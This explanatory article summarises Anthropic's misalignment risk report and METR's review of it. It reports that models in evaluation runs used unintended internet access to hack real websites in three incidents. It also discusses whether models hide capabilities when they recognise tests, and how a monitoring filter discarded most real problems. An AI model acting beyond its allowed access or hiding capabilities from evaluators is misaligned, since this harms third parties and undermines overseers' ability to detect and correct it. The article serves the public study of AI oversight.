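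The main evidence Mowshowitz lists that models weren't hiding capabilities because they recognised the tests is behavioural: the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. He also mentions results from natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, as some reassurance. None of the eight main claims is about what share of a model anyone understands. Anthropic's definition of misalignment refers to what a reasonable person would conclude with the help of "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

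Anthropic deliberately trained models to be broadly misaligned and found that their behaviour wasn't subtle, according to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*. The company took this as a sign that it would notice such a problem if one arose naturally. That inference assumes that natural faults resemble planted ones, and Anthropic concluded only that hidden misalignment of this kind was "somewhat unlikely".

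The evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

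METR therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters because an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as the models become more capable, while one based on reliable detection could still hold.

Other details in the report support METR's doubts about detection. According to Mowshowitz, models in 141,006 evaluation runs had internet access that Anthropic hadn't intended, and they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. He also reports that a second stage of filtering in the company's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, so that people can read what is left, but it also discarded most of the real problems in two of the tests.

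Anthropic had been open about much of this. It published the figures that its critics used, and its report acknowledged that models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believed. It raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" after recent security incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It never claimed to have ruled out misalignment. A company that has to decide now whether to use a model can reasonably combine several imperfect kinds of evidence, and METR's best guess was the same as Anthropic's.

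Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but made no redactions, and METR says the process didn't change its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. They could judge Anthropic's reasoning from its evidence, but they couldn't run its models, repeat its interpretability measurements, or plant a fault to see whether Anthropic would find it.
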